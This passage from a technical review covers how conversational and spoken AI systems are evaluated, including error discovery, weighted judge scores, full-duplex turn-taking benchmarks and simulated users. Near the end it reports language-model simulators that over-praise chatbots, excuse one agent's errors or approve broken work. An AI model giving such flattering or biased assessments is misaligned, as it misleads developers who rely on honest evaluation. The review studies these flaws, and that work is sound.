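A chatbot could have a rate of zero for all three faults in the birthday dinner example and still irritate users, perhaps by answering every question with six paragraphs. An overall rating would probably reflect their annoyance, but it wouldn't identify the cause.

Longer lists help, but developers can't anticipate every fault, and a new version of a system may introduce new ones. Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025), in *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, point out that language models have trouble finding errors that their instructions don't mention. Their method, SEEED, groups similar conversations. If a group doesn't match any known type of error, a language model writes a definition for a new type.

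Researchers tested SEEED by hiding half of the error types in three datasets during training, then measuring how often it correctly grouped replies with the hidden errors. It correctly grouped 62% of these replies in the ABC-Eval conversations, but only 30% and 22% in the other two datasets. Every reply in the test contained an error, so the task was easier than finding unknown errors among mostly good replies. For now, someone has to read a sample of conversations without a checklist to find new types of error.

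A prompted detector's performance can depend heavily on the data. In the same experiment, GPT-4o's accuracy on these error types was 42% for ABC-Eval and 19% and 17% for the other two datasets. The datasets have different error types, some of which may be harder to tell apart. Mendonça and colleagues found differences between languages too, with DeepSeek-V3 doing much worse in Spanish and French.

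Instructions that work for people may not work for models. Finch, Paek and Choi found that examples that had helped human annotators made ChatGPT-3.5 less accurate. In pilot tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, adding positive examples to the prompts increased false positives, while using only negative examples improved precision. A detector is still a judge model, so anyone who applies it to a new kind of conversation needs to check its accuracy on those conversations.

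### Weights bring back overall judgment

A developer eventually has to decide whether version B is better than version A. If B contradicts itself less often but ignores the user more often, someone has to decide how much each behaviour matters, because the rates alone don't determine which version is better.

In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype car assistant in text-only conversations with a simulated driver. GPT-5-mini, prompted to act as the judge, checked each exchange for eight types of failure, such as forgetting earlier information or missing a constraint. In one example, a driver asks for a route without tolls or motorways, and the assistant keeps recommending the same motorway.

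After each conversation, the judge also gave a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each of four qualities: following instructions, handling context, planning and safety. The overall score was

C = (d₁/2 + d₂/2 + d₃/2 + d₄/2 + T) / 5

where the d terms are the four scores and T is the share of the driver's requests that the assistant completed. A conversation passed if C was at least 0.75.

Suppose an assistant completes every request and gets full marks for everything except safety, where it gets 0. With equal weights, its overall score is 4/5, or 0.8, so it passes. If safety counted double, the score would be 4/6, or 0.67, and it would fail. Negi and colleagues made the weights adjustable but used equal ones in their experiments.

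The judge agreed well with people on the overall assessment. Twelve annotators scored 37 conversations, and GPT-5-mini's average kappa with them was 0.68, slightly above the 0.65 between annotators. Its F1 score for pass or fail verdicts, measured against the majority of annotators, was 94, the same as the human average. This F1 score is weaker evidence of agreement if most of the 37 conversations failed. In the main experiment, 83% of conversations failed when the simulated driver was trying to cause problems, and at that rate a judge that failed every conversation would have an F1 score of 91 for detecting failures.

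The agreement figures don't cover the eight failure labels for individual exchanges, which are the part of the method that could show developers what to fix. The labels can also give a different impression from the overall verdict. When the simulated driver was not trying to cause problems, the judge found a missed constraint in 44% of conversations, but only 19% failed overall.

One could fit the weights to users' ratings, as Finch and colleagues did when they tested which behaviours predict quality. But false facts had little connection with the students' ratings, perhaps because people often don't notice them. Weights based on those ratings would therefore do little to penalise a chatbot for making things up, so they would be a poor choice for evaluating a chatbot that gives medical advice.

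## How can behaviour in spoken conversation be measured automatically?

A program can detect some behaviours in speech from timing alone. For example, timestamps show when the system starts talking during a user's mid-sentence pause. Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Full-Duplex-Bench*, the first version of the benchmark (v1), a few months before v1.5. They had already made both complaints about *Talking Turns* in that paper.

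One alternative to trained judges and user studies is to play the same recorded user speech to every system and record each system's output in time with the input. A speech recogniser then finds the start and end of every word the system said, and fixed rules are used to classify what it did. As in any test with recorded input, the user can't react, so the recording continues even if a system talks over it.

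### The takeover rate

The main measure in v1 is the takeover rate. A takeover is any speech by the system that is not a backchannel, and v1 counts an utterance as a backchannel if it lasts less than a second and contains fewer than two words. The takeover rate is

TOR = (TO₁ + TO₂ + … + TOₙ) / n

where n is the number of clips and TO is 1 if the system took over in that clip and 0 if it stayed silent or only backchannelled. A system that takes over in 54 of 216 clips has a rate of 25%. Whether that is good depends on what the user was doing.

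| Scenario | Clips | Desired takeover rate | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause: the user stops briefly but has not finished | 216 real, 137 synthetic | Low | – |
| Backchannel: the user speaks at length | 55 real | Low | How often the system backchannels, and when |
| Turn end: the user finishes | 119 real | High | Delay before the reply |
| Interruption: the user cuts in with a new request | 200 synthetic | High | Delay, and GPT-4o's rating of the reply from 0 to 5 |

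To judge the timing of backchannels, v1 uses recordings that 118 people had listened to, saying "hmm" or "yes" wherever it seemed appropriate. It divides each clip into windows of 200 milliseconds and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap:

JSD = ½ Σ P(i) log₂(P(i) / M(i)) + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂(Q(i) / M(i))

Here P(i) is the share of the system's backchannels in window i, Q(i) is the share of people's, and M(i) is the average of the two. Suppose a system backchannels once, in the most popular window, which contains 20% of people's backchannels. This is the best possible timing for a single backchannel, but the divergence is still 0.61, far from 0, because the other 80% of people's backchannels are in windows where the system was silent.

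### Telling a pause from the end of a turn

A takeover rate means little on its own, because a system that never stops talking has the best possible rates for turn ends and interruptions and the worst possible rate for pauses. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a new full-duplex system and lists its v1 results next to published ones, in a table that leaves out the synthetic pauses.

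| System | Takeovers: pauses | Takeovers: backchannel clips | Takeovers: turn ends | Takeovers: interruptions | Delay at turn ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 98% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 0.27 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 48% | 64% | 34% | 87% | 0.95 s |
| Gemini Live 2.0 | 31% | 9% | 66% | 89% | 1.30 s |
| PersonaPlex | 66% | 33% | 99% | 100% | 0.07 s |
| Chen and colleagues' system | 27% | 15% | 100% | 100% | 0.44 s |
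| GPT-Realtime | 12% | 0% | 100% | 97% | 1.47 s |

Moshi and Freeze-Omni took over at pauses more often than at turn ends, so they showed no ability to tell the two apart. GPT-Realtime's excellent takeover rates could come from a long wait, because its average delay is longer than any of the pauses selected for the real clips (0.4 to 1 second). A timer that replies after 1.2 seconds of silence would also ignore those pauses and answer at nearly every turn end, without processing any speech content. The system by Chen and colleagues can't be relying on a long wait alone, since it typically replies within half a second. We therefore need the delay as well as the takeover rates to distinguish good prediction from a long wait.

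Developers still use these measures. *D2* (2026), which presents another family of full-duplex models, reports v1 takeover rates but subtracts the pause rate from 100, so that a higher number is better.

### When both sides talk at once

Version 1.5 tests what a system does when it hears speech while it is talking. Lin and colleagues synthesised all the user speech. They imitated a user who has turned to face someone else by making the voice 8 decibels quieter, weakening the high frequencies and adding two reflections. For background speech, they used a different voice, made it 15 decibels quieter, muffled it and added an echo.

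| Scenario | Trials | Expected reaction | Desired stop latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user interrupts with a new request | 200 | Respond | Low |
| The user backchannels | 99 | Resume | High |
| The user talks to someone else | 100 | Resume | High |
| Someone talks in the background | 100 | Resume | High |

GPT-4o puts the system's reaction into one of four classes:

- **Respond:** the system addresses what the overlapping speech was about.
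- **Resume:** it ignores the speech and continues what it was saying.
- **Uncertain:** it expresses confusion, for example by asking the user to repeat.
- **Unknown:** it says something irrelevant or stays silent.

A program that detects speech supplies two delays:

stop latency = time the system stops − time the user starts

response latency = time the system speaks again − time the user stops

Response latency should be low in all four scenarios.

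Suppose a system is describing a museum when the user asks, "Wait, is it open on Mondays?", speaking from 6.0 to 7.8 seconds. The system stops at 6.5 seconds, a stop latency of 0.5 seconds, and at 8.7 seconds it says that the museum is closed on Mondays, a response latency of 0.9 seconds. Its reaction is "respond", which is what the benchmark expects. If the user had instead turned away and said, "Grandma, I'll call you back," a system that stopped and replied with the same timing would fail, because it should have kept talking.

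The table gives the share of trials in which each system reacted as expected.

| System | Responds to interruptions | Resumes after backchannels | Resumes after speech to someone else | Resumes after background speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime (December 2024) | 78% | 70% | 2% | 4% |
| Nova Sonic v1 | 24% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 33% | 93% | 99% | 30% |
| Freeze-Omni | 72% | 80% | 25% | 25% |
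| Moshi | 50% | 6% | 19% | 7% |

GPT-4o Realtime responded to 78% of true interruptions, but also to 91% of speech addressed to someone else. Amazon's Nova Sonic responded to only 24% of true interruptions and 10% of speech addressed to someone else. Lin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between responsiveness and holding the floor. GPT-4o Realtime typically stopped within about 0.2 seconds in every scenario, which suggests that it stopped for almost any sound and generated its response afterwards. Gemini fits the trade-off less well, because it responded to 70% of background speech but only 33% of true interruptions.

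These commercial systems are now old. GPT-4o Realtime was a preview from two years ago, and OpenAI and Google have both released newer voice models since. Li and Chu (2026) report a more recent result in *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* for their system, which learned turn-taking from real telephone calls. It responded to 69% of interruptions and resumed after 98% of backchannels, but after only 44% of speech to someone else and 36% of background speech. So recognising who the user is talking to was still hard for at least one system in September 2026.

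The latencies also need careful interpretation. Nova Sonic's stop latency was 0.64 seconds for backchannels and 2.25 seconds for interruptions, although it resumed after nearly every backchannel and so should have had a high stop latency there. This is probably because "uh-huh" is short, which leaves less time to measure. The systems' response latencies after backchannels averaged between 1.3 and 3 seconds, so a reaction that GPT-4o classes as "resume" can apparently include a noticeable silence, which a user might find as disruptive as a wrong answer.

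### The judge that remains

Both versions use a prompted judge instead of one trained on telephone calls. *Instruct-FD* (2026) says that v1.5 added judging by a language model, but v1 already used GPT-4o to rate replies to interruptions.

Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o only transcripts, not audio, to reduce bias, a concern because GPT-4o Realtime is one of the systems under test. But transcripts omit tone and hesitation, and a speech recognition error could change the class GPT-4o assigns. The paper doesn't compare GPT-4o's classes with human labels. Most of the categories are fairly concrete, so GPT-4o may well be accurate, but a few hundred human labels would show how often it confuses a response with a resumption.

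The other measures also use trained models. Both versions need a speech recogniser, and v1.5 also needs a speech detector to find when the system starts and stops speaking. A recogniser that often misses "mm-hm" would make a system seem to backchannel less than it does. Such errors are easier to find than a judge's errors, because anyone can listen to the recording and check the timestamps.

### The same system with a different voice

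A system can score differently on the same recordings. PersonaPlex, an open model from Nvidia, takes a short voice sample that determines how it sounds. In August 2026, a team at JSALT, a summer research workshop on speech technology, released *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0 model outputs*, an archive of 11 runs on all 727 clips. Two of these are PersonaPlex runs that differ only in the voice sample.

| PersonaPlex | Voice NATF2 | Voice VARF0 |
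|---|---|---|
| Takeovers at synthetic pauses | 23% | 64% |
| Takeovers at real pauses | 34% | 72% |
| Takeovers in backchannel clips | 20% | 42% |
| Takeovers at turn ends | 96% | 98% |
| Delay at turn ends | 0.40 s | 0.02 s |

The difference at synthetic pauses is larger than the gap between Freeze-Omni and Gemini Live in the original results. Someone who compared two systems without controlling the voice could easily attribute a difference that large to the models.

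If a system starts speaking before the user has finished, its delay is negative, and the benchmark's program changes negative delays to zero before averaging. An average delay of 0.02 seconds therefore means that the system nearly always spoke too early or just as the user finished. Because the measure treats lower delays as better, it rewards systems that interrupt as well as those that respond immediately.

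The other published runs of PersonaPlex fit the same pattern. Its takeover rate over all 353 pause clips works out at 63% in its developers' results, and at 30% and 69% in the two JSALT runs. Soltani and Boulianne (2026) also measured 30% in *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue*. Their results for Freeze-Omni were close to the original for pauses and turn ends, but its takeover rate after interruptions was 57%, compared with 87% originally. They had used a newer version of the speech recogniser, among other changes, and we can't tell from the results which change mattered.

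### Timing that depends on what the speaker wants

Even a perfectly repeatable takeover rate may not measure good turn-taking. A user who says, "Why do I always leave this to the last minute?" and then goes quiet might want an immediate answer or might be thinking aloud. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that v1 of *Full-Duplex-Bench* does not connect its measures to human preferences, and they leave developers to decide which behaviour they want.

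Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, try to make this connection. Their benchmark, TACT, is based on the idea that the right moment to reply depends on the speaker's intent. A speaker may want an immediate answer, want a considered answer, ask a rhetorical question, intend to go on talking, invite a backchannel or similar contribution, or abandon the turn. TACT contains 9,728 episodes, mostly from five collections of human conversation. The system being tested also gets a profile of the speaker's usual behaviour, such as how long they tend to pause.

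In TACT, at least three annotators label the intent in each episode. Their votes supply 70% of the final probability for each intent, and a language-model judge supplies the other 30%. The annotators' agreement was 0.73, where 1 would be perfect, so people often disagree about what a speaker wants. Using probabilities instead of a single label preserves that uncertainty.

For each intent, Shamsaie and Modarressi used human conversations to estimate when people reply and how often they stay silent. The timing score for an episode is

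score = 1 − ∫ w(t) (P(t) − S(t))² dt / ∫ w(t) dt

P(t) is the share of people who would have started to reply by time t. S(t) is 0 until the system starts to reply and 1 afterwards. The weight w(t) emphasises the moments that matter for that intent. The calculation runs from 2 seconds before the end of the user's turn to 5 seconds after it.

An example with equal weights and simplified timing shows the effect. Suppose 95% of people would answer a direct question, all after 0.2 seconds. A system that also answers after 0.2 seconds scores almost exactly 1. Now suppose the question is rhetorical, so only 15% would reply, all after 2.6 seconds. The same quick answer scores 0.41, while silence scores 0.99. A fixed rule that requires a reply after every completed question would count both quick answers as successes.

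TACT combines this score with others for the length of the reply and for disruptive overlap. The best of the 11 system configurations tested, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47, compared with 0.86 for people. People don't reach 1 because each person's timing differs from the average. The systems did best when the speaker wanted an immediate answer. After rhetorical questions, people stayed silent 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the best system. People started 63% of invited backchannels while the speaker was still talking, whereas no system exceeded 14%.

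### How well TACT matches human judgments

Shamsaie and Modarressi had five people judge 1,280 held-out episodes, then compared these judgments with automatic scores across 88 combinations of system and condition. TACT's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the human judgments, compared with 0.46 for fixed-window measures in the style of v1. A fixed-window version that took intent into account reached 0.62, so about half of the improvement came from knowing the intent and the rest from scoring the timing continuously.

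This is good evidence that v1's measures miss something people care about. It is weaker evidence that TACT would do equally well elsewhere, because its developers tested it on their own episodes, and many trained metrics for text that did well in such tests did much worse on other datasets. TACT's expected timings also come from particular collections of English conversation, so the complaint about training corpora applies to TACT too, though it uses them only to learn broad timing patterns, not to train a complete judge.

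The v1 rules and TACT rank the 11 configurations quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from two configurations. Moshi is second under the v1 rules, helped by its fast replies, but tenth in TACT. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, set to think for longer before answering, is seventh under the v1 rules and second in TACT. Without these two, the rankings differ only in the order of the top two. The older v1 rules can still separate many weak systems from strong ones, but they can badly misjudge a system that is unusually quick or slow to reply.

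TACT still needs annotators to label every new episode, but researchers can then reuse the labels for any number of systems. The language-model judge may make the same mistakes as the systems it helps to score, so TACT also has a version that relies only on annotators.

### Scoring people, and changing the language

Another way to check a measure is to apply it to people. Soltani and Boulianne built two French versions of v1 from real conversations. One uses informal telephone calls between Canadians, and the other uses European recordings of people who thought they were booking hotels through a machine but were talking to a hidden human operator. The table compares the people in these recordings with PersonaPlex, which speaks English. A Llama model rated the replies from 0 to 5.

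| Measure | PersonaPlex, English clips | PersonaPlex, French calls | PersonaPlex, French hotel | People, French calls | People, French hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers at pauses | 30% | 45% | 23% | 19% | 4% |
| Takeovers at turn ends | 94% | 79% | 80% | 77% | 99% |
| Delay at turn ends | 0.32 s | 0.88 s | 1.13 s | 0.17 s | 0.33 s |
| Takeovers after interruptions | 96% | 73% | 87% | 86% | 92% |
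| Delay after interruptions | 0.15 s | 0.35 s | 0.60 s | 1.59 s | 2.15 s |
| Rating of the reply | 4.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.93 | 2.83 |

Soltani and Boulianne conclude that most timing measures behave similarly across languages, while content ratings drop sharply when the system and the user speak different languages. The drop in content ratings is clear. The conclusion about timing holds well for Freeze-Omni, whose takeover rate at pauses was 53% on the English clips and 54% on both French sets. PersonaPlex changed more, and its two French results for pauses are further apart than either is from its English result. The kind of conversation may therefore matter as much as the language. People's takeover rates at pauses also varied, from 4% in hotel bookings to 19% in calls with friends and family.

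People would not score highest on this benchmark. They took far longer than PersonaPlex to reply after an interruption, and in the hotel recordings a simple French system that chained separate models got a higher average rating than the human operator (3.47 against 2.83). The rating comparison uses only 38 clips, and the confidence intervals overlap. A developer who kept reducing the delay after interruptions would make the system behave less like these people.

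Soltani and Boulianne describe this as a trade-off between optimising the metrics and preserving naturalness, but they didn't ask anyone to rate naturalness. Their results show that people don't achieve the best possible scores, but users might still prefer a machine that responds to interruptions faster than a person would. Human scores can still help developers judge whether a metric is worth improving further. For example, if people take over at 19% of pauses in friendly calls, a system that does so at 15% has little to gain from reducing its rate to zero.

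### Whose definition of a backchannel?

Jiang and colleagues criticise existing full-duplex benchmarks for each defining backchannels, fillers and interruptions in its own way, without a basis in the linguistic study of conversation. For example, "I see" is on the list of backchannels used to train the *Talking Turns* judge, but v1 counts it as a takeover because it has two words. Li and Chu require a backchannel to be both short and on a list.

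The v1 rule can also make the opposite error, treating a real reply as a backchannel. If a user asks whether a shop is open and the system quickly says "Yes," the answer counts as a backchannel, and the system is scored as not having replied. This may explain why the takeover rate for people in the French telephone calls was only 77%, even though Soltani and Boulianne selected turn ends after which the other person began a turn within a second. Many of the remaining replies were probably one-word answers such as "oui".

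Benchmarks can use the same label, such as "pause handling", for different tests. The real pauses last from 0.4 to 1 second in v1, more than 0.7 seconds in the French versions, and at least 0.6 seconds in TACT. A system that waits 0.65 seconds before speaking could stay silent through many of the pauses in v1 but interrupt every French one. The benchmark names are also easy to confuse. Lu and colleagues point out that Full-Duplex-Bench and FD-Bench are unrelated series.

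Researchers can at least measure how much a definition affects the scores, because the scoring starts from saved recordings. The JSALT archive includes every system's audio and a timed transcript. Anyone could change the backchannel rule to allow "I see", or count "yes" as a reply when it follows a question, and recalculate the takeover rates without running the systems again.

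## Can simulated users replace participants?

Recorded user turns are cheap to reuse, but they can't react to the system. *Instruct-FD*, which tests whether full-duplex systems follow instructions about turn-taking, plays recorded user speech, and this limits each conversation to about two system turns. Human participants can react, but developers have to pay them again to test each new version. A simulated user can react and costs little to run again, but it is useful only if it produces results similar to those from human participants.

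### Giving a language model a goal and a persona

Most simulated users are general-purpose language models given a prompt. In τ-bench, where an agent serves airline or shop customers, the prompt describes what the customer wants, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The simulator writes a message, the agent replies or looks something up, and they continue until the simulator ends the conversation. A program then checks the final database.

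The prompt can also include a persona. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) told some simulators only that they were "a human user" and gave others a persona suited to the task, such as an adult recently diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. The simulators could end a conversation after the fourth turn, and every conversation stopped after the tenth.

Even when researchers keep the goal, persona, prompt, simulator and starting database the same, conversations vary between runs because language models choose words partly at random and each message depends on the one before. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks three times with each of four simulators. One agent's success rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points, so a two-point improvement in a single run could easily be noise.

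### One agent, 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 US adults to replace τ-bench's simulator as the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, producing 495 conversations. The agent, GPT-5.2, also attempted the tasks with 31 simulators.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with a simulator. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

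The conversations suggest why. In one task, the user plays a customer who wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't say which order it was, so the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's.

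Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined several such comparisons into the User-Sim Index:

USI = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The D terms cover communication style, how much information the user gives and when, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average of scores calculated as

score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is people's. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 47.6. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, across groups of tasks of similar difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's, with 100 for a perfect match.

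The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another. But a higher index doesn't guarantee a more accurate success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.9, yet its calibration error was 8.6 points, lower than DeepSeek's 11.9 and close to the 8.1 between groups of participants. For developers who only want to know how often their agent succeeds, the calibration error is more useful than the whole index.

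Simulated feedback was also too generous. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale. Its ratings of how human-like the agent seemed were higher by 55% of the scale. However, it was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

People often disagreed with τ-bench's scoring too. They considered the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures. Some participants may not have noticed that the agent had changed the wrong booking, but other researchers have also found errors in τ-bench's tasks and scoring.

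The gap between simulators and real customers could be larger than these results suggest. The participants were playing a role, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants had not followed the instructions well. Those who remained were probably easier to serve than ordinary customers, who can be confused or careless.

Changing the prompt did not easily fix the problem. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points.

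### Errors across tasks and groups of people

Seshadri and colleagues tested a different agent, GPT-4o, on τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing only the simulator, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Published scores for an agent are therefore hard to compare if they come from different simulators.

To get tasks of varying difficulty for the comparison with people, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and simulator, then picked three tasks at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). This selection set the average simulated success rate at 50%. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

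This overall difference is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. The average error across the six levels was 15.1 points.

The first of these errors may come partly from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks may have failed every run by chance. This doesn't explain the second error. If chance had distorted the scores of the 60% tasks, another simulated run should have moved them towards 68%, the average for all retail tasks, but they fell to 39%. Still, there were only three tasks at each level.

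The researchers also compared groups of about 40 participants each, though the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had 22.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
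| US, African American Vernacular English, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Chance alone would produce a calibration error of about 5 points in a group of 40 people with four tasks each, so small differences in the last column mean little. The difference in success between the two US dialects was statistically significant after accounting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, but the differences between countries were not. A single simulated success rate would not have shown that the agent served one group of Americans much worse than another.

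Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of those with people. People misunderstood the task or completed only part of it more often than simulated users did. A developer who relied on the simulator might keep correcting the agent's actions when customers mainly needed the agent to ask clearer questions.

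### Too much praise, too much detail

Liu, Yun and colleagues looked beyond customer-service role play, collecting 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, including health, travel, job applications and poetry. They had seven simulators pursue the same goals with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot, then compared the simulated and real conversations on eight dimensions. The table shows some of the results. A distance of 0 means that a kind of feedback or personal information was equally common in simulated and real conversations.

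| User | Words per conversation | Distance: feedback | Distance: personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, specific persona | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, specific persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
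| Gemma 3, specific persona | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

The prompted simulators wrote far more than people did, praised the chatbot more and disclosed more about their supposed lives. Giving them a specific persona made the oversharing worse, perhaps because the models tended to mention every detail in it. Some of the difference in praise could be because the real users had talked to other, mostly older chatbots.

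The simulators' requests also sometimes differed from people's. In conversations about job applications, people mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit a résumé, while GPT-4o-mini tended to generate questions about how to improve one. A chatbot could do well with this simulator by giving good advice, even if it wrote poor résumés.

### Training a model to be a user

UserLM, the closest to real people in most of these comparisons, is a model trained to imitate users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to predict the user's messages instead of the chatbot's. GPT-4o briefly summarized what the user wanted in each conversation, so that researchers could later give UserLM a goal. UserLM also learned when to end a conversation, which models prompted to act as users rarely do.

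UserLM's messages look much more human than GPT-4o's. An AI-text detector's average confidence that a person had written the messages was 80% for UserLM, 90% for real users and 3% for GPT-4o. UserLM may have done well in Liu, Yun and colleagues' tests partly because many of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data.

GPT-4o averaged 74.6% on 65 maths and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues call the lower score more realistic, but they didn't have people attempt the same tasks. UserLM often added demands that weren't in the original task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, so it may have made the tasks harder than a person would.

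On τ-bench, UserLM and three other models trained to behave like people all produced lower success rates than the participants did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions. UserLM had learned to imitate casual chatbot users, which did not prepare it to play a customer with a detailed task, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Its index score was 62.0, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o.

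### A simulated user that speaks

A spoken simulator has to decide when to talk as well as what to say. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* uses OpenAI's GPT-Realtime as an automated examiner that works through a conversation in stages. To book a restaurant table, for example, it asks for dinner tonight or tomorrow, gives the party size, gives a contact name, and then asks the system being tested to confirm. If the system hasn't dealt with the current stage, the examiner repeats or rephrases its request before moving on.

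The examiner has a fast setting, in which it may interrupt or backchannel, and a slow setting, in which it waits until the system finishes or pauses for too long. The setting can change the gap between two systems' scores. With the fast examiner, Moshi scored 2.76 out of 5 and Freeze-Omni 2.62 on keeping track of which person or thing the user meant. With the slow examiner, they scored 3.84 and 2.86.

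A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave these scores. Its correlations with human annotators ranged from 0.59 for handling corrections to 0.69 for safety. That comparison checks only the judge, so it doesn't show whether the examiner talks, interrupts or loses patience as a person would. We therefore can't tell how well the systems would have done with people.

*Instruct-FD* objects that using GPT-Realtime as the examiner "reduces reproducibility" and limits the test to what that model can do. It offers no measurements, but the concern about reproducibility is reasonable. If OpenAI changed the model, a later team would be testing new systems with a different simulated user. Replacing a judge is easier because the new judge can score the saved recordings, while a new examiner has to hold every conversation again. The benchmark's software accepts other examiners, so using an open model with fixed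 weights would remove much of this risk, if the model could play the role well enough.

*Instruct-FD* instead uses a program that plays recorded user speech according to fixed rules. The program normally waits for 1.5 seconds of silence before playing the next recording, but when it has to interrupt, it starts three seconds after the system begins talking. Every system therefore receives the same words, but only in very short conversations.

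GPT-Realtime was also one of the three systems tested, and it scored highest for corrections, tracking and safety at both speeds. It may well be the best of the three, but its conversations could also have gone more smoothly because the examiner was the same model.

### Simulators that favour one agent

Checks of human-likeness can miss this kind of bias. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues gave a simulated user ten faults, one at a time, such as changing its goal, making it stop early, or telling it to approve broken work. They tested whether four published suites for evaluating simulators scored the faulty version lower than the normal one.

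The suites from *SimulatorArena* and SWE-Together each detected six of the faults, VISTA's detected five, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. All four missed a simulated user that excused one agent's errors and gave it warmer feedback, even though this changed the agents' scores and ranks. The suites mostly check whether a simulated user writes like a person and pursues the right goal, and a user with this bias can still do both. VISTA's best measure almost always gave higher scores to groups of simulated users instructed to approve broken work than to normal groups.

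Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built a suite that detected all ten faults, but they chose the faults themselves and designed the suite to fill the gaps they had found, which makes the result less impressive. The suite still needs data from people because it detects favouritism by comparing the simulator's ranking of agents with one based on real users' reactions.

### Do rankings survive?

A simulator that raises every agent's score by 12 points would still rank them correctly, but one that states all its requirements at once hides the difference between an agent that asks good questions and one that guesses. Neither τ-bench study shows how often simulators distort comparisons between agents, because each tested only one agent with people.

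The best evidence comes from six simulators that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with an agent to create things such as apps and designs. Each simulator's reactions produced a ranking of nine agents, which the researchers compared with a ranking from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

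C is the number of pairs of agents in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in the opposite order. Nine agents form 36 pairs. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* had the highest agreement, 0.67 (C = 30, D = 6). A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.44 (C = 26, D = 10). With so few agents, 0.44 is not significantly better than chance at the 5% level.

The Sonnet 5 simulator nevertheless behaved more like real users and was more faithful to their individual goals and requirements. Resembling people and ranking agents correctly are therefore partly separate abilities. The reference ranking also has a weakness, because a judge model labelled the real users' reactions, and the same model labelled the simulated ones.

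One pair of conversations shows how a ranking can go wrong. A simulated user asked two agents for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. It called both results "perfect", although one agent delivered the image files and the other only supplied prompts to paste into an image generator.

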